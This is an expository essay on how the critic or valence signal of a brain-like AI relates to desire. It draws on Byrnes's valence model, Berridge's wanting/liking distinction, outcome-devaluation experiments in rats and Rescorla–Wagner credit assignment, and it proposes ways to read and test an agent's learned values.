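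Some researchers interpret the dopamine findings differently. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) describes work by John Salamone and others in which changing an animal's dopamine didn't change which food it preferred when both were free. When the better food took work, more dopamine made the animal work harder for it. Peciña's mice might therefore have been more willing to make an effort, without finding the cereal more attractive. Even if Salamone is right about what dopamine does, "wanting" and "liking" could still be separate.

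Two recent studies of people fit the division, though less directly. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), activity in the nucleus accumbens during a food cue differed between offers that people went on to accept and offers they declined. Part of the prefrontal cortex responded most strongly to whether juice then arrived. This pattern resembles "wanting" followed by "liking", but the researchers did not ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice, and they call their interpretation inferential. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026), participants did rate how much they wanted and liked seven snacks, first from pictures and later while tasting them. The reduction that the researchers associate with depression was in anticipation.

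### Byrnes's hedonic tone

Byrnes's valence is closer to "wanting" than to "liking". In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he says that cheese having incentive salience basically means that paying attention to it produces a thought with positive valence. He also considers it almost a tautology that people do things when the thought of doing them has positive valence. Someone who does a chore they dread must find some aspect of it motivating, even if it's only the idea of getting it over with.

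A negative score doesn't have to mean dislike either. Someone solving an equation might think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that this won't help, and drop the idea. The thought had negative valence but was not unpleasant. Conversely, worries and pains can stay in mind despite their negative valence. Byrnes attributes this to a separate mechanism of involuntary attention.

Pleasure comes in through another signal. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence series appendix A*, calls it hedonic tone and suggests that the Steering Subsystem produces it. The actual valence is then a weighted average of hedonic tone and the critic's valence guess:

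valence = w × guess + (1 − w) × tone

The weight w is 1 in defer-to-predictor mode, 0 in override mode, and usually somewhere in between.

This would explain how someone can be motivated to do something unpleasant. In Byrnes's sweater example, hedonic tone is negative during the walk upstairs, but the positive guess outweighs it.

A massage shows the other role of hedonic tone, which is to train the guess. The massage feels good, so thoughts about it gain value, as thoughts about the cake did, and a week later the idea of booking another one is appealing. Since the guess learns from the actual valence, the prediction error is the valence minus the guess. Substituting the formula above gives

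error = (1 − w) × (tone − guess)

If a thought stays the same for long enough and w is below 1, the guess for that thought drifts towards the hedonic tone. A person having a massage can therefore keep thinking about how nice it is, without wanting to do anything else, for as long as the tone stays positive. A memory of the massage gives little or no pleasure of its own, so its guess gradually falls. Byrnes says this is why fondly recalling a massage becomes less motivating if done too often.

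Many readers have objected that pleasure can't come from innate circuits, because they get pleasure from friendship and discovery. One asked how a circuit specified by genes could recognise an email from a close friend. Byrnes replied that the circuit doesn't have to, because many of its inputs come from the Thought Assessors. Someone lying in bed might think of evidence that other people admire them and feel pleased, although nothing has happened in the room. In an AGI built this way, people couldn't work out the reward just by watching events in the world, so they would have to record it inside the agent.

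Byrnes is less confident about hedonic tone than about the rest of his account of valence. He put much less thought into it, and estimated a 30% chance that he would consider it importantly wrong within a year or two. His later updates, most recently in April 2026, clarify the idea without retracting it. Berridge's experiments support a distinction between motivation and pleasure, but they don't show that the brain combines them in a weighted average.

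### Four signals on the stairs

A recording from a brain-like agent could capture at least four quantities: the reward, the prediction error, the learned value and the final valence. In Byrnes's account, hedonic tone serves as the reward, and the valence guess is the learned value. The invented numbers below show how the four can differ for someone fetching a sweater. Learning is slow in this example, so the guess is still 6 when the person first puts the sweater on.

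| Moment | Reward (tone) | Learned value (guess) | Weight on guess | Final valence | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the stairs | −4 | 6 | 0.75 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Sweater just on | 8 | 6 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Sweater just on, after many cold evenings | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 8 | 0 |

On the stairs, the final valence is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−4) = 3.5, so the person keeps climbing. An observer who saw only the reward would correctly infer that the walk was unpleasant, but might wrongly expect the person to turn back. The prediction error is also negative, because the walk feels worse than the guess alone would suggest. By the last row the error is zero, even though the person is warm and comfortable. The error would also be zero for something the person neither expected nor got, so it is a poor measure of either motivation or pleasure.

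The learned value comes closer, but it can still be wrong. Suppose the person's knee starts to hurt badly and the tone on the stairs falls to −20. The guess of 6 has not yet changed, but the final valence is now 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the person drops the plan. An observer would need the final valence to predict what an agent will do next, but the learned value might be more useful for predicting what it will do in other circumstances, such as when its knee no longer hurts.

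The recorder could also pick up the wrong valence. Byrnes thinks the valence signal also goes to the world model, as one of many bodily feelings, so people can imagine a valence they don't have. He compares this to someone who says "I would be so incredibly angry!" about an imagined situation while their heart beats only slightly faster than usual. If a recorder picked up an imagined valence, it would show what the agent expected to feel, and the agent could be mistaken. Byrnes also believes the brain has smaller reinforcement-learning systems for narrow tasks such as controlling muscles. A critic in one of those might score how smoothly an arm moves, and we couldn't tell from that score why the person is reaching for the door.

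### Which signal is a desire?

Even if an observer could record all four, it would be unclear which, if any, was the agent's desire. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and their theories lead to different answers.

According to dispositional theories, versions of which Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith have defended, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, the final valence is the better measure of wanting because it determines whether a thought leads to action, but a single reading wouldn't be enough. An observer would have to check whether the person still went for the sweater if it was in the car, or if a blanket was closer. Everyday statements about what people like also cover more than one moment. Byrnes points out that "I like to play golf" has to do with many thoughts over hours or days, only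 some of which are pleasant. On a dispositional theory, it is also clear that the rats wanted to touch the shock rod while the laser was on, however much it hurt.

A standard objection is that a creature could have desires without being able to act on them. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, beings who care a great deal about the weather but cannot move or even try to. Timothy Schroeder's reward theory allows for such creatures. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argues that desires typically cause motivation and pleasure, but that reward is what makes them desires. Roughly, a creature desires something for its own sake when its brain treats that thing as a reward, so that representing it as the case contributes to the signal that drives reward learning. Schroeder identifies that signal with dopamine release.

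If Schroeder is right, an observer should look at what feeds the learning signal and treat the critic's score as indirect evidence. The person on the stairs wants warmth, because warmth produces the reward, and values the sweater as a way to get it. But the theory is hard to apply to a critic. The robot looking for its charger got a positive prediction error when it reached the doorway, even though the doorway brought no reward. If a positive prediction error is enough to make something a reward in Schroeder's sense, the robot desired the doorway for its own sake, which seems wrong. If only the original reward counts, the man who became a football fan to fit in with his friends may not really desire football, which also seems wrong.

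Peter Carruthers uses "valence" to mean something closer to liking. In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft, he describes positive valence as seeing or experiencing something as good to some degree, which doesn't require the concept of goodness. People often make decisions by imagining their options and noticing how good each one seems. But he thinks the brain's reward system can also set up a goal without this step, and that such goals are what Berridge calls "wanting".

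Carruthers gives the example of playing solitaire during a day of writing. He decides that this will be his last game, loses, and finds himself playing another, although he is bored and doesn't expect to enjoy winning. He doesn't think habit can fully explain cases like this. People with an addiction may make elaborate plans to get a drug, take it in an unfamiliar way if they have to, and become very upset if they can't get it. Habits are usually easy to interrupt, and interrupting them rarely upsets anyone.

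On Carruthers's view, a critic that scored how good things seem would miss any goal that the agent had adopted without evaluating it. Byrnes would presumably reply that the next game of solitaire must have had positive valence, or Carruthers wouldn't have played it. They are partly just using the word "valence" for different things. But whether a particular agent can keep pursuing a goal that its critic scores low is a factual question. Byrnes's design rules this out unless hedonic tone makes up the difference. In other designs, people could check by recording the critic's scores while the agent worked towards a goal.

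Carruthers's division may also be too neat. He writes that stimulating the brain's "liking" areas makes animals enjoy food more without making them eat more, but Berridge and colleagues found that opioids in the hotspots increased both. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), a conference paper, disputes his further claim that valence is a single kind of state shared by all the senses and emotions. It cites evidence that the brain's responses to pleasant and unpleasant tastes mostly differ from its responses to pleasant and unpleasant sights. The brain does seem to have a common signal for comparing unlike options, but the paper argues that this signal is value, not valence. A critic's single score would then correspond to that signal, and people could learn from it what the agent was likely to choose, but not what it enjoyed, if anything.

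## Can a stored value outlive the reason for it?

A critic's scores come from past experience, and the reasons for them can disappear without the agent detecting the change. If someone removes the charger at the end of a corridor, a robot that has learned to value the corridor may keep scoring it highly for some time. Psychologists have tested for the same effect in animals since the 1970s, using a procedure called outcome devaluation. They spoil a reward that an animal has learned to work for, then see whether the animal keeps working.

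### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then take the lever away and make the food undesirable, either by letting the rat eat as much of it as it wants or by letting it eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally they bring the lever back and count the presses. The rat should press less if it presses because it wants the food, but as much as before if it presses simply because the lever is there.

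No food arrives during this last stage. If it did, the rat could press the lever, taste the food and learn directly that pressing is no longer worthwhile. A fall in pressing would then show only that rats learn from bad results. Without food, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately: the lever produces this food, and this food is now disgusting.

Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that produces nothing, so the researchers also need a comparison group. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and the other free. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, explain that one food was sugar pellets and the other grain pellets. Some rats then learned an aversion to the food they had earned, and the control rats learned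 an aversion to the free food. Both groups had therefore been ill and come to dislike a food, but only the first had lost its reason to press.

That group pressed less than the controls in both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments. A follow-up test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats' pressing must therefore have depended at least partly on what they expected to get for it. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed.

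### From action to habit

In 1982 Adams reported that, with practice, behaviour can stop depending on what its outcome is now worth. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses cut back when the food was spoiled, but rats that had made 500 did not. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour a habit. If a critic's score drives the habit, that score has outlived the reason for it.

Dickinson argued in 1985, however, that a habit forms when an animal stops experiencing any link between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, so the amount of practice may not be what matters. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed less. Some reward schedules also weaken the link from the start. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an interval schedule,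 food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing beyond a certain speed produces no more food. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment that matched rats on the two schedules so that each press was equally likely to produce food. Spoiling the food reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule.

Dickinson's idea could explain why very long training sometimes fails to produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats working for alcohol on a ratio schedule still pressed less if they had just had access to alcohol, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, used an interval schedule and tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days. Devaluation reduced pressing after 8 days, but not after 2 or 16. So an observer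 couldn't tell from the number of repetitions alone how out of date a value was likely to be.

Showing that repetition creates habits is even harder in people. The first apparent success came in 2009, when Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks and then let them eat their fill of one. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's study, in which longer training made no such difference.

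In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had 2 practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The researchers then disconnected the equipment on one wrist, told the students so, and showed them the signals again without any shocks. The extra practice did not make students more likely to keep protecting the disconnected wrist.

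Later results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that habits grew with training when people used a game-like phone app in daily life, although the most engaged users, who had the most practice, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and found no sign of habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes a version of Tricomi's task that used money instead of snacks. Longer training again made no difference, and the researchers suspect that many apparent habits in the original task were not habits, since someone who still wants the snack has a good reason to keep pressing.

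De Wit and colleagues point out that people who keep responding for something worthless may have a strong habit, or may just be bad at working out what their actions now lead to. Their behaviour would look the same in both cases.

### Cached and recomputed values

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the rat results by proposing that the brain has two ways to evaluate an action. It can look up a cached value, a stored estimate that changes only when the animal acts and experiences what follows. It can also plan, using a model of the world to work out where the action leads and how good that outcome is now. Planning is slower and takes more effort, but it reflects any update to the model, while a cached value may be out of date. Daw and his colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience,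 so the brain usually plans early in training and switches to cached values once long practice has made them reliable.

A short calculation shows how long a cached value can last. Suppose pressing a lever has a cached value of 1.0, the food is now worth 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Under the temporal-difference update, each experience of the worthless food removes a tenth of the remaining value. After n such experiences the value is

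V = 0.9ⁿ

This gives about 0.48 after 7 outcomes and 0.10 after 22. The values of earlier steps fall even more slowly, because each is updated only from the value of the next step. If the value of walking to the lever also started at 1.0 and there is no discounting, it is 0.9ⁿ(1 + n/9) after n outcomes.

| Worthless outcomes experienced | Cached value of pressing the lever | Cached value of walking to the lever | Recomputed value of either |
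|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0 |

The top row corresponds to the start of the test in a devaluation experiment. A rat that relied entirely on cached values would begin with the same score for the lever whether its own food or the free food had been spoiled. The score would then fall at the same rate in both groups as no food arrived, so both groups would press equally often. Adams found this pattern after long training.

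Real brains don't keep the two kinds of value so separate. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked people to rate an irrelevant feature they had seen while making a choice. Rewards changed the ratings, but the change depended on whether the choice had been right, which people could only work out from a model of the task. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release in rats that had just eaten their fill, even though the cue had not yet led to any unwanted food. An AI system could likewise train its critic on outcomes simulated by its world model, and its cached values would then catch up sooner than the table suggests.

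### The salt experiment

A stored value can also be too low. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that put liquid straight into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rats got a 9% salt solution, roughly three times as salty as seawater. A different lever came before a sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

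After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt, and the first time it appeared that day, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. More than 80% of them made the facial expressions that go with a pleasant taste.

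The rats had only ever found salt this strong disgusting, so they couldn't have learned the new attraction from experience. They approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third one, so they weren't just more excitable. The rats enjoyed the salt when the researchers gave it to them later in the session, but this did not make the lever any more attractive. Some of the old aversion returned once the rats' salt levels had recovered, though they hadn't tasted the strong solution in between.

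Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recomputes the pull of a cue each time the animal meets it. They use a formula by Zhang and colleagues, which comes to the following if one leaves out later events:

pull = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the body and brain. It equals 1 in the state where the animal learned about the cue, so log κ is 0 and the pull is just the learned value. If the salt lever's learned value is −2 and a lack of salt raises log κ to 5, the pull becomes +3. The increase has to be specific to salt, or the other two levers would have become more attractive too.

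With these invented numbers, someone who read only the learned value would get −2 on both days. That value would correctly describe the rats' past experience and predict their behaviour while they had enough salt, but it would not show that they were about to run towards the lever. Similarly, an AI agent's critic could give a low score to something the agent would pursue in a state it had never been in, or a high score to something the agent no longer has a motive to pursue.

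### Why thirsty rats did worse

Rats do not always adjust when their needs change. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them without giving any rewards. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water would be the better choice. Other rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty, away from the lever, did favour the lever.

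*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) explains both results by distinguishing the learned valence guess from the innate circuits that can override it. The guess can take thirst into account only if the animal has learned from experience that drinking when thirsty is good. The salt rats had no comparable experience with salt, so Byrnes thinks the change came from the innate circuits. On both days, a Thought Assessor predicted an imminent taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, so on the second day it responded to the same prediction with positive valence. On this account, the valence guess for the lever could have stayed negative while the actual valence turned positive.

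The rule for thirst is presumably innate too, but Byrnes thinks the warning came too late for the rule to apply. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press their lever, walk to the drinking place and open a flap. In Byrnes's view, predictions of bodily events such as tasting or salivating mostly vanish when the event is more than a few seconds or a few steps away, while the valence guess can reach much further ahead.

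Several experiments support the idea that distance matters. Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained to press a lever while hungry still pressed it often when full, but did not open the flap to get the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, they injected half of the rats with lithium chloride immediately and the others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test also performed the first action less. Apparently,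 they had to taste the sugar and find it disgusting before they lost interest in the more distant action.

Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to look for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Someone who read his valence guess at breakfast would have correctly predicted that he would go looking for watermelon, but not that he would be unable to eat it.

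In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this. After Dickinson gagged, even the distant idea of watermelon would probably have turned his stomach, so some bodily predictions must reach further in people than the theory implies. Byrnes isn't sure about the salt experiment either. The rats may at times have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and their valence guess may have generalised from that. Something similar seems to have happened in a variant of the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water. Those rats adjusted at once, perhaps because the drink tasted like ordinary water, which they had often drunk when thirsty.

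Recording the critic would distinguish between the two explanations of the salt result. If the innate circuits were responsible, the valence guess would have stayed low and only the actual valence would have changed. If the critic had generalised, the guess would have risen. With an artificial critic, researchers could test for this generalisation in advance by pairing the same thought with different bodily signals, such as those for a full and a nearly empty battery.

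### When Byrnes's critic would be out of date

The valence guess scores a thought that may include an action's expected outcome as well as the action, so it is not simply a cached value for each action. Byrnes gives the example of walking to a shelf to get some candy. The walk has no appeal at first, but the thought as a whole scores well because it includes the candy. After enough trips, the walk itself gains value, and he may find himself on the way to the shelf without thinking about candy.

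Suppose the critic adds up the values of the active concepts, and after many trips the walk is worth 4 and the candy 6. Then the candy makes him ill, and its value falls to −6.

| Thought | Score before the illness | Score after the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the shelf to get candy | 10 | −2 |
| Walking to the shelf | 4 | 4 |

If he thinks of the candy, he drops the plan without first making a disappointing trip. If he thinks only of the walk, the old score still applies and he goes. Byrnes objects to the usual description of such habits as "model-free", because the world model produces the thought of walking just as it produces the thought of candy. Byrnes distinguishes a plan from a habit by whether the thought includes the consequences. An observer would therefore need to know what the agent was thinking of when it got a score of 4.

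Thinking of the outcome helps only if the critic's value for that outcome is up to date. Dickinson had watermelon in mind when he set out, but his critic still rated it highly. He might have stayed away if he had known what the wine had done, since his thought would then have included being sick. But if Byrnes is right that the critic learns little from hearsay, a brain-like AGI might hear and believe that something it valued had become worthless, yet still score it highly. This would depend largely on whether the news brought to mind another concept that the critic already scored as bad.

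### A devaluation test for an artificial agent

Researchers could test an artificial agent in much the same way as the rats. Suppose a robot has learned to carry water to a greenhouse because its reward depends on healthy plants. The researchers let it watch someone install automatic sprinklers. Before it carries water again, they record the critic's score for carrying water and for an equally well-practised task that the sprinklers don't affect, such as sweeping up leaves. If only the score for carrying water falls, that score depended on the plants' need for water. If neither falls, the robot may be relying on an old value.

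The robot may also have failed to understand what the sprinklers do. De Wit and colleagues checked their participants' understanding by asking them to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they were that the disconnected wrist would get no more shocks. Researchers could check whether the robot's world model predicted that the plants would survive without its help. They could also score the action alone, the outcome alone and the two together to see which had kept its value.

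Such a test would be easier to run on software than on rats. Researchers could switch off learning, so the robot's scores would not change during the test even if it did carry water. They could also make two copies of the robot and show the sprinklers to only one. To look for motives that might appear in a new state, they could repeat the readings with a low battery, a damaged wheel or nobody watching. But they would have to think of the right state to try. The salt lever would have seemed reliably repellent to anyone who had tested only hungry, thirsty and well-fed rats.

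Researchers have run a simulated version of the procedure on some computational models of the brain. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) describes an artificial agent that got a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then entering a food tray. After moderate or extensive training, the researchers changed the reward to −1 to represent poisoned food and tested whether the agent still pressed the lever.

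*Reward Bases* (2024) applies the idea to dopamine. In the animal experiment it simulates, a lever that had led to a devalued reward produced a smaller dopamine response than one that led to a valued reward. The difference appeared on the first trial, before the animals had received any of the devalued reward from the lever. A standard temporal-difference critic can't reproduce this, because nothing has happened to change the lever's value. The Reward Bases model learns a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies it by a weight for how much the animal currently wants that type. If a lever has a food value of 1.0 and the weight on food drops from 1 to 0.2 after a meal, the lever's score drops to 0.2 at once.

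This solves the problem only when the agent's needs change. If one lever's food went bad while the agent was still hungry, the weight on food would stay at 1, and the lever's stored food value would be as out of date as an ordinary critic's.

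## When a thought scores high, which concept in it carries the value?

If a critic gives a high score to the thought of hanging a moon poster above the bed, the agent may like the moon, posters, or decorating. The critic scores the thought as a whole, so an observer has to divide that score among the thought's concepts to learn what the agent values.

Byrnes offers a simple model for this in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. A thought consists of many interlocking pieces, and its valence is roughly the sum of their values, each weighted by attention:

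V = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … = Σ aᵢwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the value the critic has learned for concept i, and aᵢ is how much attention the thought gives that concept. Byrnes's example is a teddy bear on a bed. The invented numbers below show two ways of thinking about it.

| Concept | Learned value | Attention when admiring the bear | Attention when noticing the mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| This teddy bear | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
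| Teddy bears in general | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fuzzy things | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Thing on my bed | −2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Score of the thought | | 4.4 | −0.1 |

The bear has a learned value of 8 in both thoughts, but it contributes 4 points to the first score and only 0.8 to the second. An observer needs the contributions to explain one decision, but the learned values are more useful for predicting what the agent will do in other situations.

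Byrnes treats a concept's value as a learned rule of thumb, such as "the more a plan involves the moon, the more likely it is to be worth doing", rather than a judgement about anything in particular. He and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, yet "capitalism" has a positive value for him and a strongly negative one for the friend. The disagreement mostly cancels out because they also disagree about what counts as capitalism. Someone who compared only the two learned values would wrongly expect the two friends to argue about every policy.

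### Many splits fit the same scores

If each concept had its own input to a linear critic, engineers could look up its weight. Anyone who has only the scores must infer the weights from them, which may be impossible. Suppose that "moon" and "poster" always occur together, with full attention on each, and that the pair always scores 6. The moon could be worth 6 and the poster 0, or each could be worth 3, or the moon 10 and the poster −4. More observations of the same kind would not help, because every split that adds up to 6 fits them equally well. The splits make different predictions only when the agent thinks of the moon without a poster.

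Small variations in the thoughts are not enough either, unless the scores are measured very accurately. Suppose one thought gives slightly less attention to the poster, 0.9 instead of 1, and scores 5.7 instead of 6. A tenth of the poster is then worth 0.3 points, so the poster is worth 3 and the moon 3. If the second score had been 6.0, the same calculation would have given 0 for the poster and 6 for the moon, and a score of 5.4 would have given the reverse. An error of 0.3 points in one score can therefore make either concept appear to carry all the value.

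### How learning history divides the credit

The critic itself has to settle on one split, and which one depends on how it learned. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn which cues predict a reward or punishment. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, calls it the cornerstone of modern theories of such learning. In the notation used above, it is

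Δwᵢ = α aᵢ (r − V)

where r is the reward that follows and V is the total prediction from all the cues present. This is the same update that raised the value of Byrnes's cake, with the reward as the target. Because all the cues share a single prediction error, they compete for credit.

Suppose a moon poster brings a reward of 6, the concepts "moon" and "poster" both start at 0, and α is 0.25. The first error is 6, so each concept gains 1.5. The total is now 3, so the next error is 3 and each gains 0.75. With more repetitions, both end up at 3. If "moon" learned twice as fast as "poster", perhaps because it was more noticeable, the final values would be 4 and 2.

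Other histories lead to other splits, even though the moon poster always ends up with the same score.

| Learning history | Value of moon | Value of poster | Score of moon poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Moon alone first, then together | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Poster alone first, then together | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Each alone first, then together | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the second row, the moon already predicts the whole reward when the poster first appears, so the poster gains no value. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Steinberg and colleagues overcame it by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons. Leon Kamin discovered it in experiments on fear, which Eelen (2018) describes in *Classical Conditioning*. Animals first learned that a stimulus such as a light predicted an electric shock. Kamin then presented a sound with the light, and the shock followed both. When he later played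 the sound alone, the animals did not respond to it, although a shock had followed it every time before.

In the last row, each concept starts with a value of 6, so together they predict a reward of 12, but the reward is only 6. Both values fall to 3, even though the agent got a reward every time. Rescorla found this effect in animals too.

Experience with one cue alone can also change what an animal learns about another. In an experiment that Eelen describes, three groups of animals received the same number of shocks after cues A and B together. One group also received B alone without a shock, and another received B alone with a shock. The first of these two groups reacted most strongly to A, and the second reacted least. Counting only how often A came before a shock would not have predicted this difference.

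Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is. Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that Maes and colleagues relied on a single control procedure and paid too little attention to how noticeable and distinct the cues were. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* points out that three newer theories predict little or no blocking if the cues are similar or involve the same sense. Even when blocking appears in people, it can be small. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, 200 participants judged which cues caused an allergy, and the average rating was 0.55 for blocked cues and 0.61 for comparison cues. So a concept learned later may still have value even if an older concept already predicted the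 reward.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also can't explain how an animal revalues an absent cue. If the moon and the poster have each reached 3 and the moon alone then brings a reward of 6, the rule raises the moon to 6 and leaves the poster at 3. Many animals would respond less to the poster as well. Gershman explains this with a learner that tracks its uncertainty. From the pair, this learner concludes only that the two values add up to 6, so when it discovers that the moon is worth 6, it lowers the poster to 0. An ordinary artificial critic stores a 3 for each concept without recording that the 3 is provisional. If it recorded its uncertainty as Gershman's learner does, engineers could look up where the division of value between concepts was still unsettled.

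Values can also shift while an agent is only thinking. Someone planning a trip to the gym might keep switching between thoughts of their New Year's resolution and thoughts of the gym's noise and cold. Because each thought leads to the other, Byrnes expects the resolution to become a little less motivating and the noise a little less off-putting. A record of the agent's rewards alone would therefore not be enough to work out how value is divided among its concepts.

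### Concepts that can't get credit

A critic can assign value only to concepts that reach it. In a 1960s experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats salty water from a tube that set off a light and a noise whenever they touched it. Some rats became ill, from X-rays or from lithium chloride in the water, and others got an electric shock two seconds after drinking. The researchers later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill drank less when the water was salty, but the light and noise did not put them off. The rats that had been shocked did the opposite. Eelen considers the original study's methods weak, but others have repeated the result many times.

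All the rats had experienced the same taste, light and noise, so a rule that shared credit equally among active concepts would have predicted the same aversions in both groups. Byrnes suggests that wiring may explain the difference. The Thought Assessor that predicts nausea may receive signals about taste but not about sights and sounds, while the one that predicts freezing in fear may receive the reverse. In the formula, a missing connection works like an attention of 0, so the concept's weight never changes.

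Rats can learn to avoid a taste they had hours before getting sick, and Eelen mentions a record of 24 hours. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons in the brain's taste area stay in a special chemical state for several hours after firing, which could let them receive credit long after the taste is gone.

The psychologist Martin Seligman became ill one night after eating filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. He later learned that he probably had flu, but he still couldn't stand the sauce. His world model had the right explanation, but his critic had attached a negative value to the concept of béarnaise sauce, which had nothing to do with the illness. Someone who read his critic would have been right to conclude that he disliked the sauce, but wrong to infer that it had harmed him.

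With an artificial agent, engineers would know which signals each critic head receives. They could rule out many concepts before analysing any scores.

### Fighting an enemy and avoiding traffic

Adding up the values of a thought's concepts seems to fail for some ordinary thoughts. Suppose an enemy is worth −8 to someone and fighting is worth 1. The thought of fighting the enemy should then score −7, and even lower if the person comes to hate the enemy more. But people who hate an enemy more usually like the idea of fighting it more. "Avoid traffic" raises a similar problem, because it is appealing even though it includes traffic, which is bad.

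Byrnes first answered that "enemy as the target of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with a positive value, even though the plain concept of the enemy has a negative one. One reader objected that he had made up concepts after the fact to fit the model, and had given no reason to think that suitable ones would always exist. The reader also asked how a person comes to have the particular set of concepts that explains their valences. Byrnes conceded that he hadn't justified the model and said that little else in his series depended on it. He expected a weaker version to hold, in which valence is roughly linear in some circumstances. But he did not want to work out the details in public, because he would rather people took longer to discover how the cortex represents concepts.

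The objection is serious. If researchers are allowed to add a new concept for every thought that doesn't fit, the sum can reproduce any set of scores, and the values can't be used to predict the scores of thoughts the agent hasn't had yet. To test the additive model fairly, they would have to identify the concepts from activity in the world model before looking at the scores.

In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote this part of his account. He now applies the sum only to the valence guess, not to the actual valence. He thinks an innate override explains the pleasure of imagining an enemy's defeat. With traffic, he suspects that people mostly picture clear roads, which are good. They may also switch between imagining the traffic jam and feeling relieved that they will miss it, and the relief probably involves innate circuits too. He isn't sure of the details. He feels strongly that the guess is roughly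 linear, for reasons involving brain anatomy and algorithms that he does not set out.

The revision makes the claim easier to test but doesn't remove the difficulty, because the critic learns its guess from the actual valence. After enough overrides, it should come to predict them. Suppose the scores it has to learn are −8 for an enemy, 8 for a friend, 5 for fighting the enemy and −5 for fighting the friend. The two enemy scores imply that fighting is worth 13, and the two friend scores imply that it is worth −13. If the critic really is linear in these three concepts, no single value for fighting can fit all four scores. Its guess must then stay wrong for at least one of the four thoughts, and the innate circuits must keep correcting it, however familiar the thought becomes. Researchers who could record both the guess and the actual valence could check this.

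### Tasks that no sum can solve

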